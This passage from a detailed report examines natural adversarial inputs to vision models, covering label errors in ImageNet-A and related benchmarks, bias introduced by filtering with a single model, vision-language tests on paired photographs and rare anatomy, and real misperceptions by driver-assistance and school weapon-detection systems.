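That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A, compared with 1.5% to 5.6% for five other test sets they examined. They treat the figure as a lower bound because it excludes wrong labels on pictures where the models disagree. But the calculation depends on the two models sharing mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. This is doubtful for pictures chosen because classifiers misread them, so the true share could be lower than 5.8%. The estimate is compatible with the volunteer's 10%, but it doesn't show whether filtering increased the share of wrong labels.

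ImageNet-Hard has a much higher share of wrong labels. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched 5,464 of them to definite verdicts in ReImageNet. For 32% of the matched images, none of the benchmark's accepted answers is correct. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated that 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard's labels were wrong, but they did not describe how they checked.

When Guo applied ImageNet-Hard's filter to ImageNet, 54% of the remaining images had wrong labels, so the cleaning by ImageNet-Hard's builders probably removed some wrong labels but not all. A wrong label that nobody noticed would remain in ImageNet-Hard, because images stayed in unless someone flagged them, whereas ImageNet-A included only images that a student chose.

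Requiring people to approve each item, as Lau and colleagues also did, seems to work for questions about images too. AdVQA consists of questions that fooled models and that people then checked for validity. Its annotators disagreed less often than those of a comparable unfiltered set.

In the other half of ImageNet-Hard, the volunteer found wrong labels on 41% of the images with a clear verdict. The share was 34% for sketches and 66% for pictures from ObjectNet, of which there were only 32. ObjectNet's labels record what the photographer placed in front of the camera, so many of these "wrong" labels may correctly name objects that nobody could recognize from the picture.

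ImageNet-O is meant to exclude ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a picture that shows one of them amounts to a wrong label. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random ImageNet-O pictures and found an ImageNet class in 20.2% of those they could judge. Some of ImageNet-O's classes overlap with ImageNet's. For example, a picture from the class "analytical balance" also shows a "scale". In other pictures, an object from an ImageNet class appears in the background.

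These mistakes penalize better models. A strong classifier that recognizes oranges in the background gives a confident answer, which the test counts as a failure to detect an unknown object. A weaker classifier that misses the oranges has low confidence and gets credit.

About one in five ImageNet-O pictures shows a known object. Filtering for confident answers should have raised that share, yet it is higher in other test sets drawn from the same large ImageNet collection, at up to 53%. The manual selection for ImageNet-O therefore probably removed some pictures of known objects.

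### Failure rates after correcting the labels

The same counts give a better estimate of how often classifiers really fail. Of all the images in a pool, the share that survives a filter *and* has a correct label is f × (1 − θ). For ImageNet-A's rule applied to ordinary ImageNet images, this is 2.3% × 0.76, or about 1.7%. Guo's measurements allow the same calculation for other rules:

| Failure rule | Images kept (%) | Wrong labels among them (%) | Correctly labelled failures (% of pool) |
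|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 wrong on the central crop | 23.5 | 28 | 17.0 |
| ResNet-50 wrong on all ten crops | 10.1 | 28 | 7.3 |
| Same, with a score of at most 15% for the labelled class | 6.9 | 28 | 5.0 |
| Same, choosing among only 200 classes (ImageNet-A's rule) | 2.3 | 24 | 1.7 |
| All 66 classifiers wrong on the central crop | 3.8 | 61 | 1.5 |

The first and last rows cover the whole validation set, and the others cover only its 10,000 images from ImageNet-A's classes. For a single ResNet-50, the failure rate depends far more on the choice of rule than on the labels. Correcting the labels reduces each failure rate by about a quarter, while the rates under the mildest and strictest rules differ tenfold.

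The last column still overstates the share of natural adversarial inputs under each rule, because a correct label is only one of the requirements. Some of the correctly labeled images show several objects, and a classifier may have named one that the label doesn't mention. Others show a breed of dog that most people would confuse with another.

Vasudevan and colleagues removed most wrong-label cases by reviewing every apparent mistake of one strong classifier from 2022. The classifier made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 ImageNet images for which earlier reviewers had listed several acceptable answers. The five reviewers judged that 298 of these apparent mistakes (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or badly labelled images. They judged the other 378 to be real mistakes and called 155 of those major.

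The 155 major mistakes amount to about 0.8% of the images. This is probably the best available estimate of a base rate on a standard benchmark, because it accounts for wrong labels, images with several valid answers, and the severity of each mistake. It applies only to one model and to photographs that ImageNet's creators had already screened for clear labels. The reviewers were also unusually thorough. They confirmed that one yellow car was a taxi by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up that city's taxis.

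Bad labels also account for a large share of the remaining errors on images outside the original ImageNet. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 100 of the same classifier's apparent mistakes on ImageNet-V2 and found that 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels.

### Are the verified images still hard?

If wrong labels explained all the difficulty, models would do as well on the correctly labelled survivors as on ordinary images. Guo tested this by keeping only survivors for which ReImageNet and ReaL both confirm that the labelled class is the only one present. The 36 classifiers from the other two groups, which had played no part in the filtering, then classified the images:

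| Filter: classifiers that must fail | Images kept | Wrong labels (%) | Average accuracy on kept images (%) | Verified images | Average accuracy on verified images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 38 | 28 | 694 | 50 |
| At least 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 42 | 22 | 444 | 44 |
| All 66 | 1,892 | 61 | 7 | 41 | 25 |

With the middle filter, accuracy doubles from 22% on the filtered images to 44% on the verified ones, but the same classifiers average 79% on all validation images. The verified images are therefore much harder than usual, even for models that were not used to select them. Results on ImageNet-V2 are similar, with average accuracy of 23% on the filtered images, 45% on the 265 verified ones and 72% on the whole set.

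Requiring both relabellings to agree makes the verified sets small. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers miss, only 41 pass this test, compared with 204 using ReImageNet alone. The requirement also removes cluttered scenes, which are a common cause of real failures. It does not exclude lookalike classes, so some of the remaining errors may be ones that people would also make.

Correcting a test set's labels changes scores less than one might expect from the number of wrong labels. On the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, the best classifier's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when Guo accepted ReImageNet's labels in addition to the original ones. But this method still counts an answer as correct if it matches a wrong original label. When Guo accepted only ReImageNet's labels, on the images that contain an ImageNet class, accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The classifier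 gained credit for answers that the benchmark had wrongly rejected, but lost credit for 13% of the answers previously marked correct because they named classes that were not in the image.

The ranking of the classifiers also changed little, with the top ten moving by at most two places. But wrong labels can change a broader conclusion. Across all of ImageNet-Hard, the 22 image-text models had an average effective robustness of −3.7 points, meaning they did worse than their ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted. Correcting the labels raised the average to +2.1 points, but many of those corrections came from two vision-language models. On the half that people had relabelled, the average rose from −12.5 to −8.4 points but stayed negative.

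Pictures of unknown objects also remain difficult after careful checking. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test from 655 ImageNet validation images that show something outside the 1,000 classes. Annotators gave each image a specific new name, compared it with similar known classes, and excluded any image they could not agree on. The researchers then paired various classifiers with methods for detecting unknown objects and set each pair to accept 95% of the ordinary ImageNet images. Every pair also accepted at least 51% of the unknown ones.

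That result shows a serious weakness, but only partly concerns natural adversarial inputs. In 358 of the 655 images, the object's true class is closely related to the one on the original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. ImageNet's annotators had accepted the wrong labels for these images, so many of the images are hard for people too.

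## Do images chosen to fool one model fool others, including today's?

Images chosen because one model misclassifies them also fool most models that are no more accurate, but clearly better models get many of them right. ImageNet-A fooled every type of network its creators had tried by 2021. By 2025 a newer model scored about as high on it as people do, so naming the object in such photographs is no longer hard for the best models. On tests made up of questions about unaltered images, the leading models of 2025 still scored far below people.

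### Evidence for shared weaknesses

An input that fools one model transfers if it also fools others that played no part in choosing it. Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to doubt that their photographs would transfer. An earlier study had found that most images crafted using one network fool only networks of the same family. Inputs that fooled the language model BERT had also not reliably fooled GPT-1, even though GPT-1 was the weaker model.

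ImageNet-A fooled every design tested, from AlexNet to DeiT. Among the changes to the training pictures, CutMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy the most, from 2.17% to 7.3%. Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, raised it to 6.6%, and Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each picture, raised it to only 4.4%.

Training on ten times more data gave an accuracy of 11.4%. The researchers also tried a different kind of data, since a network that first learns to recognize scenes might make different mistakes. They trained a ResNet-50 on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and then on ImageNet. It scored 1.56%, slightly worse than without the scene training.

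Newer designs helped most, and the largest DeiT scored 28.2%, but some of that gain came from DeiT's training. A smaller DeiT scored 19.0%, compared with 14.6% for Res2Net-50, a convolutional network of similar size. DeiT's training included Mixup, which had raised ResNet-50's score by about 4 points, so Mixup alone could explain the difference.

Training on ImageNet-A itself had not helped, but the networks' shared failures may still come as much from their original training data as from any general limit of neural networks. Nearly all of them had learned the classes from the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures.

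### The bend in the ImageNet-A curve

Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their 204 models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The curve bends sharply at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet corresponds to at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

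A simple model of filtering produces the same bend. Let e be the share of the original pool that the filter model gets wrong, and a the share that some other model gets wrong. Suppose that errors are nested, meaning that the better of two models fails only on pictures that the worse one also gets wrong. If a is larger than e, the other model fails on every survivor. If a is smaller, it fails on a/e of them. Its accuracy on the survivors is therefore

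max(0, 1 − a/e)

If the filter model's error rate e is 10%, a model that gets 12% of the pool wrong scores 0% on the filtered set, one that gets 9% wrong scores 10%, and one that gets 5% wrong scores 50%. Once a model's error rate is below e, each further percentage point of improvement on the pool adds 1/e, or 10, percentage points on the filtered set.

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the other model would do as well on the images the filter kept as on the whole pool, and the curve would have no bend. Real models fall between the two cases, but the ImageNet-A curve looks much more like the nested one. Standard classifiers get roughly 10% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes wrong, so the predicted slope is also about right. The agreement is only rough because the filter ran on a harder pool than ImageNet, and the ten-crop and low-score rules also affected which images were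 kept.

AlexNet would fail on most hard photographs however they were found, so its failure on ImageNet-A is weak evidence that it shares particular weaknesses with ResNet-50. Failures of better networks are stronger evidence. ResNet-152, a deeper and more accurate version of ResNet-50, still got 94% of ImageNet-A wrong.

The steep part of the curve also makes later progress look faster than it was. In the example above, a model that halves its errors from 10% to 5% gains 5 points of accuracy on the pool and 50 on the survivors. Taori and colleagues found that on unfiltered natural test sets, accuracy drops less at first but newer models recover the loss slowly. On ImageNet-V2, the new photographs collected by ImageNet's old procedure, even a network trained on 300 million extra images only reduced the drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. They concluded that filtering doesn't necessarily create a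 harder distribution shift.

Still, the filter explains only part of the difficulty. The images with verified labels that remained after Guo's filtering were also much harder than usual for classifiers that weren't used in the filtering. These images came from the same pool as the rest, so a change of source can't explain the difference.

### Changing the filter model

SWAG, a filtered language test, lost its difficulty even faster. It is a multiple-choice test of common sense from 2018, and its creators used models to remove the easy items. At publication, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues regard this as further evidence that a filtered set may be hard only for the kind of model that existed when it was built. But BERT also did much better than earlier models on other language tests, so its SWAG score partly reflects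 real progress.

ImageNet-A was filtered with only one fixed pair of models, so it can't show how much its difficulty depends on that choice. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this dependence with text. They filtered four English-language datasets with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on every filtered set. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

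Their method, AFLite, uses the filter model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data and gives each test item i a predictability score:

p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

AFLite removes the items whose score reaches a threshold and repeats the process until it finds few more to remove. A simple classifier can't correctly label the remaining items from the filter model's representation of the text. For most filter models, the first round alone removed more than half of the items.

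Much of the difficulty transferred. Filtering with a stronger model generally left items that were harder for all the other models too. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%.

The models' ranking was much less stable. On the most strongly filtered versions of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to score higher, though their exact order varied with the filter. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this instability is unavoidable, since models that are close to guessing will differ mostly by luck.

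When the tested model and the filter model started from the same pretrained network, the tested model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose, a pattern that luck doesn't explain. The same bias helps explain why OpenAI's CLIP L/14 scored 70.8% on ImageNet-A but only 1.86% on ImageNet-Hard, for which CLIP was the filter model.

The five people who labelled each MNLI and SNLI test item also agreed less often on the items that stronger filters selected. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest that combining several filter models might spread the disadvantage more evenly but would not resolve the disputed labels. The image results support this warning, since most of the pictures left after Guo combined 66 classifiers were mislabelled.

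People who write new test items to defeat a model seem to create a similar bias. In later rounds of the ANLI dataset, writers tried to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored near chance on these rounds, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues consider this evidence tentative because they had only a few such datasets to compare. They recommend testing a wide range of models and never measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped build it.

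### ImageNet-A scores since 2021

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to avoid most of the earlier networks' failures on ImageNet-A. With larger input images it scores 77.5%, almost 50 points above the best DeiT. CLIP learned from captioned web pictures rather than ImageNet's labelled set, which supports the idea that the earlier networks failed on the same images partly because they shared training data. But CLIP also had far more data, so we can't tell from its score whether the variety or the amount of data made the difference.

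In 2025 *Perception Encoder* reported that its model scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A, above its 86.6% average on a group of ImageNet robustness tests. A score this high leaves little room to measure further progress on ImageNet-A. If 10% of the labels were wrong, as Guo's manual check suggested, a model that always named the right object would score no more than 90%. Either fewer labels are wrong, which is possible because Guo's sample was small, or the model sometimes repeats the labels' mistakes.

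A model trained on web data may do well on ImageNet-A because it saw the test pictures during training. Nearly all of them come from public websites, where users had already tagged them, so the model may have seen the tags too. A high score alone can't rule this out. Having seen only *similar* pictures is a less likely explanation, because training on four fifths of the set did not improve results on the remaining fifth.

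Scores on the ordinary ImageNet test have almost stopped rising as well. *MoE-ViE* (2026) compares image encoders, the parts of larger systems that turn a picture into numbers, by training only a simple classifier on top of each. Its own encoder scored 88.85%, and the one from 2025 scored 88.80%. Wrong labels limit this test too, so a difference this small is weak evidence of which encoder is better.

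Other recent models score far below the best, including the noise-resistant versions of CLIP in the 2026 audit of 22 models by Jia and colleagues. In addition to object naming, the audit tested whether models could outline objects and answer questions about ImageNet-A pictures. BLIP2, a family that joins an image encoder to a language model, was particularly poor at outlining. Question-answering accuracy dropped for all the families, but least for those built on SigLIP encoders.

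The question-answering results call for some caution because GPT-4o generated the questions and answers for the ImageNet-A pictures. If GPT-4o misread a picture, a model that read it correctly would lose credit. Jia and colleagues tested image encoders with separate parts added for each task and did not include the largest commercial chatbots.

The researchers looked inside the models and found that ImageNet-A pictures activated many specialized features that ordinary pictures rarely activate. They suggest that these features distract the model from more reliable ones. But unusual photographs would probably activate rare features even when the model classified them correctly, so the finding doesn't by itself explain the errors.

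### Questions about pairs of photographs

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they can be tested on much more than naming objects. *NaturalBench* (2024) extends the idea of a natural adversarial input to a photograph paired with a question that people find easy and models get wrong.

Its creators began with captioned photographs from an existing collection. CLIP gives every combination of image and caption a similarity score S. Two photographs count as a confusing pair if a wrong combination beats a right one, for example if

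S(image 1, caption 2) > S(image 1, caption 1)

They collected about 2,000 pairs of captioned photographs that confused both CLIP and BLIP-2, and removed some 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions with a different answer for each photograph. Two people checked every answer against the image, and a question stayed only if they agreed. Including questions from a second collection of photographs, this produced 7,600 English-language items.

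Each test group has two photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model that ignores the images can't get a whole group right. This matters because many earlier tests contain questions that a model can answer from common sense alone, such as whether a picture shows a black giraffe.

The main score, group accuracy, gives credit only if all four answers are correct. In the table, the last column shows what this score would be if a model's errors were independent, which is its accuracy on single answers raised to the fourth power:

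| | Single answers correct (%) | All four correct (%) | All four, if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The gap between people and o3, the best model listed, is 37 points by group accuracy but only 11 points for single answers. The smaller gap is a better guide to how often a user would get a wrong answer to one question. Neither gap shows how often o3 errs on ordinary photographs, because the test photographs come from pairs that confused other models.

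LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o do worse on whole groups than independent errors would predict, probably because they often give the same answer to a question for both photographs. Many models favour "Yes", or option "B" in multiple-choice questions. In *NaturalBench*, adjusting GPT-4o's threshold so that two of the four answers in each group went each way raised its group accuracy from 40.5% to 75.6%. The adjustment makes the task easier, since guessing among the six possible even splits would succeed one time in six. Even so, the large gain suggests that GPT-4o often detected the difference between the photographs but still gave the same answer for both.

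The scores show little sign that filtering with CLIP put models that use CLIP as their image encoder at a disadvantage. Three of the tested models combine the same language model, Qwen2-7B, with different encoders. The one with CLIP had a group accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 28.8% and 29.1% for the other two. Their training also differed, so this is only a rough check.

InternLM-XC2-7B scored only 26.5% on the test, even though it had trained on images from one of the two source collections, but not on the questions. Training on half of the questions and photographs helped more, raising group accuracy on the other half by about 9 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 10 for GPT-4o. Similar training on ImageNet-A had not helped. Examples can therefore teach models some of the skills or answering habits that the benchmark tests.

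### Rare anatomy

In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) chose medical images for their rare anatomy, without checking whether any model misread them. The set has 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of usual anatomy, including X-rays, ultrasound images and photographs. The questions are simple, such as how many kidneys an image shows or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on.

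The unusual images include hands with extra fingers, hearts on the right side and horseshoe kidneys, in which the two kidneys have fused into one. The researchers removed any markings that gave away the answer but did not alter the anatomy. Three medical students with little experience in radiology answered the same questions as 25 models:

| | Usual anatomy (% correct) | Rare anatomy (% correct) | Rare anatomy answered as if usual (%) |
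|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 37.0 | 41.2 |

A model could score well on usual anatomy without using the image. If it always gave the textbook answer, it would get nearly all of the usual images right and all of the rare ones wrong, for an average of about 50%. GPT-5 averages 62% over the two groups and Gemini 2.5 Flash 57%, compared with 87% for the students. Gemma 3 4B has the smallest gap between the groups only because it does badly on both.

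Most of the wrong answers were the textbook answer. GPT-5 got 56.1% of the rare images wrong and gave the textbook answer on 49.1%, so that answer accounted for about seven in eight of its errors. Across the models, they answered "five" for hands with extra fingers in 74% of cases and "two" for a fused kidney in 96%. The students made the same kind of mistake, but far less often.

Such a habit is easy to learn because it is nearly always right. Horseshoe kidney affects about one person in 500, so a model that always treats kidneys as separate makes this mistake on only 0.2% of randomly chosen people. Half of the test images show rare anatomy, so the models' scores don't estimate how often they would fail in a hospital.

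Mayer and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Larger models:** In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on rare anatomy was 25.0% for the smallest model and 25.9% for one with over 100 times as many parameters.
- **A warning in the prompt:** Mentioning that the image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 for the other.
- **More reasoning:** Allowing three leading models more computation before they answered changed their accuracy on rare anatomy by only 1 to 4 points.
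- **Permission to abstain:** When leading models could answer "Unsure", they did so on an average of 2.5% of the rare images.

In another experiment, prompts wrongly described the rare form as the expected one, and the models then failed on images of *usual* anatomy. The prompt's description influenced their answers more than the image did.

The models were also poor at detecting that something was unusual. When asked whether an image showed anything atypical, they answered yes for most images in both groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it named the relevant feature in only 34.1% of the rare images it flagged.

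The test is small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy on rare anatomy runs from 38% to 50%. All the images come from public sources, so some models may have trained on them. Mayer and colleagues argue that this would make the reported scores too high. The students had medical training, and some images are easy only for people who do, though others, such as a hand with six fingers, are easy for anyone.

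### Are these new kinds of failure?

Vision-language models' failures on rare anatomy closely resemble an older weakness in image classifiers. Classifiers learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds, and vision-language models have learned to associate hands with five fingers and bodies with two kidneys. In both cases, a pattern that usually holds overrides what a particular image shows.

This weakness can cause new kinds of errors in models that also take text. They can favour "Yes" or follow a misleading description in the prompt, which a classifier can't do because it receives no question. *NaturalBench* also tests abilities that aren't needed to name an object, such as judging whether two people are looking in the same direction. Direction is harder for models than distance, and comparisons are difficult even for GPT-4o.

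Part of the problem may still lie in how the models process images. When Mayer and colleagues asked two models to draw a box around each structure before counting, the gap between usual and rare anatomy remained. They also found that image encoders produce fairly similar representations of the rare and usual versions of a body part. But they averaged these representations over the whole image, which can hide a small detail such as an extra finger, so their results don't show whether the models fail to detect the detail or detect it but still give the answer that fits usual anatomy.

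Models released after these tests have improved on broader collections of known weaknesses. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) reports that, across three groups of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66% to 84%, up from 35% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 scored 56% to 85%, up from 42% to 71% for GPT-5. The benchmark also covers models that generate images, so these gains can't be read as gains on natural adversarial inputs alone.

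## Which ordinary scenes have fooled systems in use?

Driver-assistance software has mistaken the moon for a traffic light and a picture of a stop sign for a real one, and a school's security software has mistaken a crisp packet for a gun. These are clear misperceptions, since a person can easily tell what each object was. Many of the more serious road incidents, including several that led to recalls in 2026, are harder to classify.

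A scene is a natural adversarial input only if the system misperceives something in it that people identify easily. Cars also fail in ordinary traffic for other reasons. In degraded sensing, glare or smoke obscures the sensors' view so badly that the recording no longer shows the hazard. In a bad decision, the software registers everything correctly but chooses the wrong action. Failures on the road are harder to check than errors on test photographs, which anyone can reproduce by rerunning the classifier. A road failure happens once, and often only the manufacturer has the full recordings.

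### The moon, a billboard and a truckload of traffic lights

In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video of a drive towards a low, yellow moon. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* reproduces the post, in which the owner complained that the car took the moon for a yellow traffic light and kept trying to slow down. Robitzki, in *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Moon for Yellow Traffic Light*, also reports the misreading, but says that in the video the car held a steady 64 miles per hour as the system registered one yellow light after another on an empty road.

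The moon, when a system mistakes it for a traffic light, meets every condition for a natural adversarial input. Nobody altered the scene, people recognize the moon at once, and the error is gross. In a single frame, the two look alike because both are small yellow discs above the road. But a traffic light grows larger in the picture as a car approaches it, and the moon doesn't, so a few seconds of video contains enough information to tell them apart.

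Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) describes a second owner's video of the same mistake, as well as several other misreadings. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. One owner noticed that his car always stopped at the same place in the middle of a road, and his video shows a billboard there with a picture of a stop sign. This is better evidence than most single clips because the same scene repeatedly produced the same error.

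Lau and colleagues left pictures like the billboard out of their test set because these are only depictions. The software correctly recognized the stop sign on the billboard but treated the picture as a sign that applied to the road, which hardly any driver would do.

Another clip shows a Tesla following a truck that carried traffic lights as cargo. The lights were real, so an image classifier would have been correct to label them "traffic light". The system failed to distinguish them from lights that control traffic. In a third case, from 2020, a car began to slow down on a 40-mph road because it mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, then carried on. Tesla fixed that error in a software update.

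The videos are good evidence that these misreadings occurred, but they reveal little about why. Owners posted them because they were striking, and without the software's internal records. The videos also date from 2020 and 2021, when Tesla's software responded to traffic lights and stop signs only if owners switched on a test feature. They don't show how a current version would read the same scenes.

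### False alarms from school weapon detectors

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, which searches security-camera video for guns, flagged a student who was holding a crisp packet outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

The software's mistake led to the police response only indirectly. The school district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal didn't know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended, because it had passed a suspicious image to people for a decision. The cancellation is the best evidence that the packet was a natural adversarial input, since the staff looked at the alert and decided that it showed no threat.

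A false alarm in Florida two months later is a less clear case. Software from ZeroEyes flagged a clarinet at a middle school, and the school went into lockdown. The student was in costume and had been holding the instrument like a rifle. ZeroEyes staff check each image before the company sends an alert, so people had also judged that the clarinet might be a gun. The image therefore may not have been easy for a person to read.

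### Two fatal crashes with official findings

False alarms usually cause an unnecessary stop or search, but a missed object can be much more dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, has examined two deaths in which automation failed to identify what was in front of the car.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, as the lorry was turning left across the road. The Tesla's driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. If that was the cause, the trailer was a natural adversarial input for the car, though the scene was not especially easy for a person either.

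The NTSB's 2017 report gives a broader explanation. Tesla had not designed the automation to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and the system didn't identify this one, warn the driver or brake. A dark trailer might therefore have gone undetected too. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it linked to overreliance on the automation. The findings are strong evidence that the system missed a large, ordinary object, but they don't confirm that the trailer's colour was the reason.

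The second crash has a much more detailed public record. In March 2018 a test car that Uber had equipped to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The NTSB's report of 2019 reconstructs what the software registered:

| Seconds before impact | What the software recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; class "vehicle" |
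| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; class "other" |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle" |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, so degraded sensing was not the problem. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. A wrong label alone need not have been fatal, since the car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian. But each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it failed to predict that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

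Uber's engineers made the outcome worse by programming the car to wait one second before braking hard, so that it would not react to false alarms. The software recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds for hard braking.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, which suggests that a person could have read the scene despite the darkness.

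### Flashing lights on emergency vehicles

Another group of crashes involved parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 16 cases in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit such vehicles. Distracted drivers were a main cause, but that doesn't explain why the cars themselves failed to stop. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether flashing lights could make an object detector stop detecting a vehicle.

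Researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights on it. The lights were off for 15 seconds and on for another 15. The researchers then ran four common detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), all trained on COCO, on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores swung widely and repeatedly fell below 0.4 in YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN.

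The researchers repeated the test with a smartphone and seven driver-assistance cameras, two from cars that can steer and control their own speed and five from cheaper devices that warn the driver. SSD's confidence became unstable under the flashing lights in footage from each type of equipment. In the most striking comparison, from the Tesla camera, SSD detected the car with a confidence of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

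Those two frames show only how far confidence can fall. Feldman and colleagues also filmed 14 flashing patterns with one of the cheaper cameras. Under blue lights, Faster R-CNN still detected the car with a confidence of 0.9 in about 90% of frames. Under red and blue lights, its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames, so a system that ignores detections below 0.4 would miss the car in those frames.

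To check that the lights caused the swings, the researchers pointed a light sensor at the blue ones. The light pulsed about 1.3 times a second, and the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate. The researchers attribute this to flare, stray light inside the lens, which changed the car's colours in the picture.

Driving systems often add a tracker, a program that links detections from one frame to the next. The three trackers that the team tried with Faster R-CNN did not make up for the lost detections.

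The flashing lights reduced detection confidence more in the dark. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from five metres away as daylight faded, making ten recordings at 15-minute intervals, both with and without the flashing lights. Confidence stayed high in the dark when the lights were off, and in daylight even when they were on. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. A score of 0.59 would still pass many thresholds, so this detector was far from missing the car at this distance.

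People fit such lights to make a vehicle easier to notice, and a person looking at the filmed scenes would easily see a car. The scenes are therefore good candidates for natural adversarial inputs, even though the researchers staged them.

Feldman and colleagues also looked for a remedy, first trying four existing programs that remove flare from photographs. None raised the average confidence of either detector by more than 0.01, so making a picture cleaner for a person evidently does not always make it easier for a detector. Three of the four programs also took more than 40 milliseconds per frame, too slow for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

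They then built their own system, Caracetamol. It uses a network to remove the effects of the flashing lights, passes the result to a retrained copy of the detector, and combines the output with that of the original detector on the original frame. For the retraining, a program painted artificial emergency lights onto about 27,500 night-time driving pictures. The researchers tested the parts on YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles:

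| Detector | Original: average confidence | Flare removal only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Almost all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from the retraining, which suggests that its original training data had too few lit emergency vehicles at night. YOLOv3 needed both retraining and flare removal. Its share of detections with confidence above 0.5 then rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so the benefit depends on the threshold a car uses. Flare removal and detection together ran at 27 to 50 frames a second, depending on the detector and the graphics card, compared with the 36 frames a second that the Tesla camera records.

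These results measure only how confidently the detectors find cars that are there, not false alarms, which a more confident detector may also produce. The flare-removal network had also learned from about 1,000 images in the same YouTube collection, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

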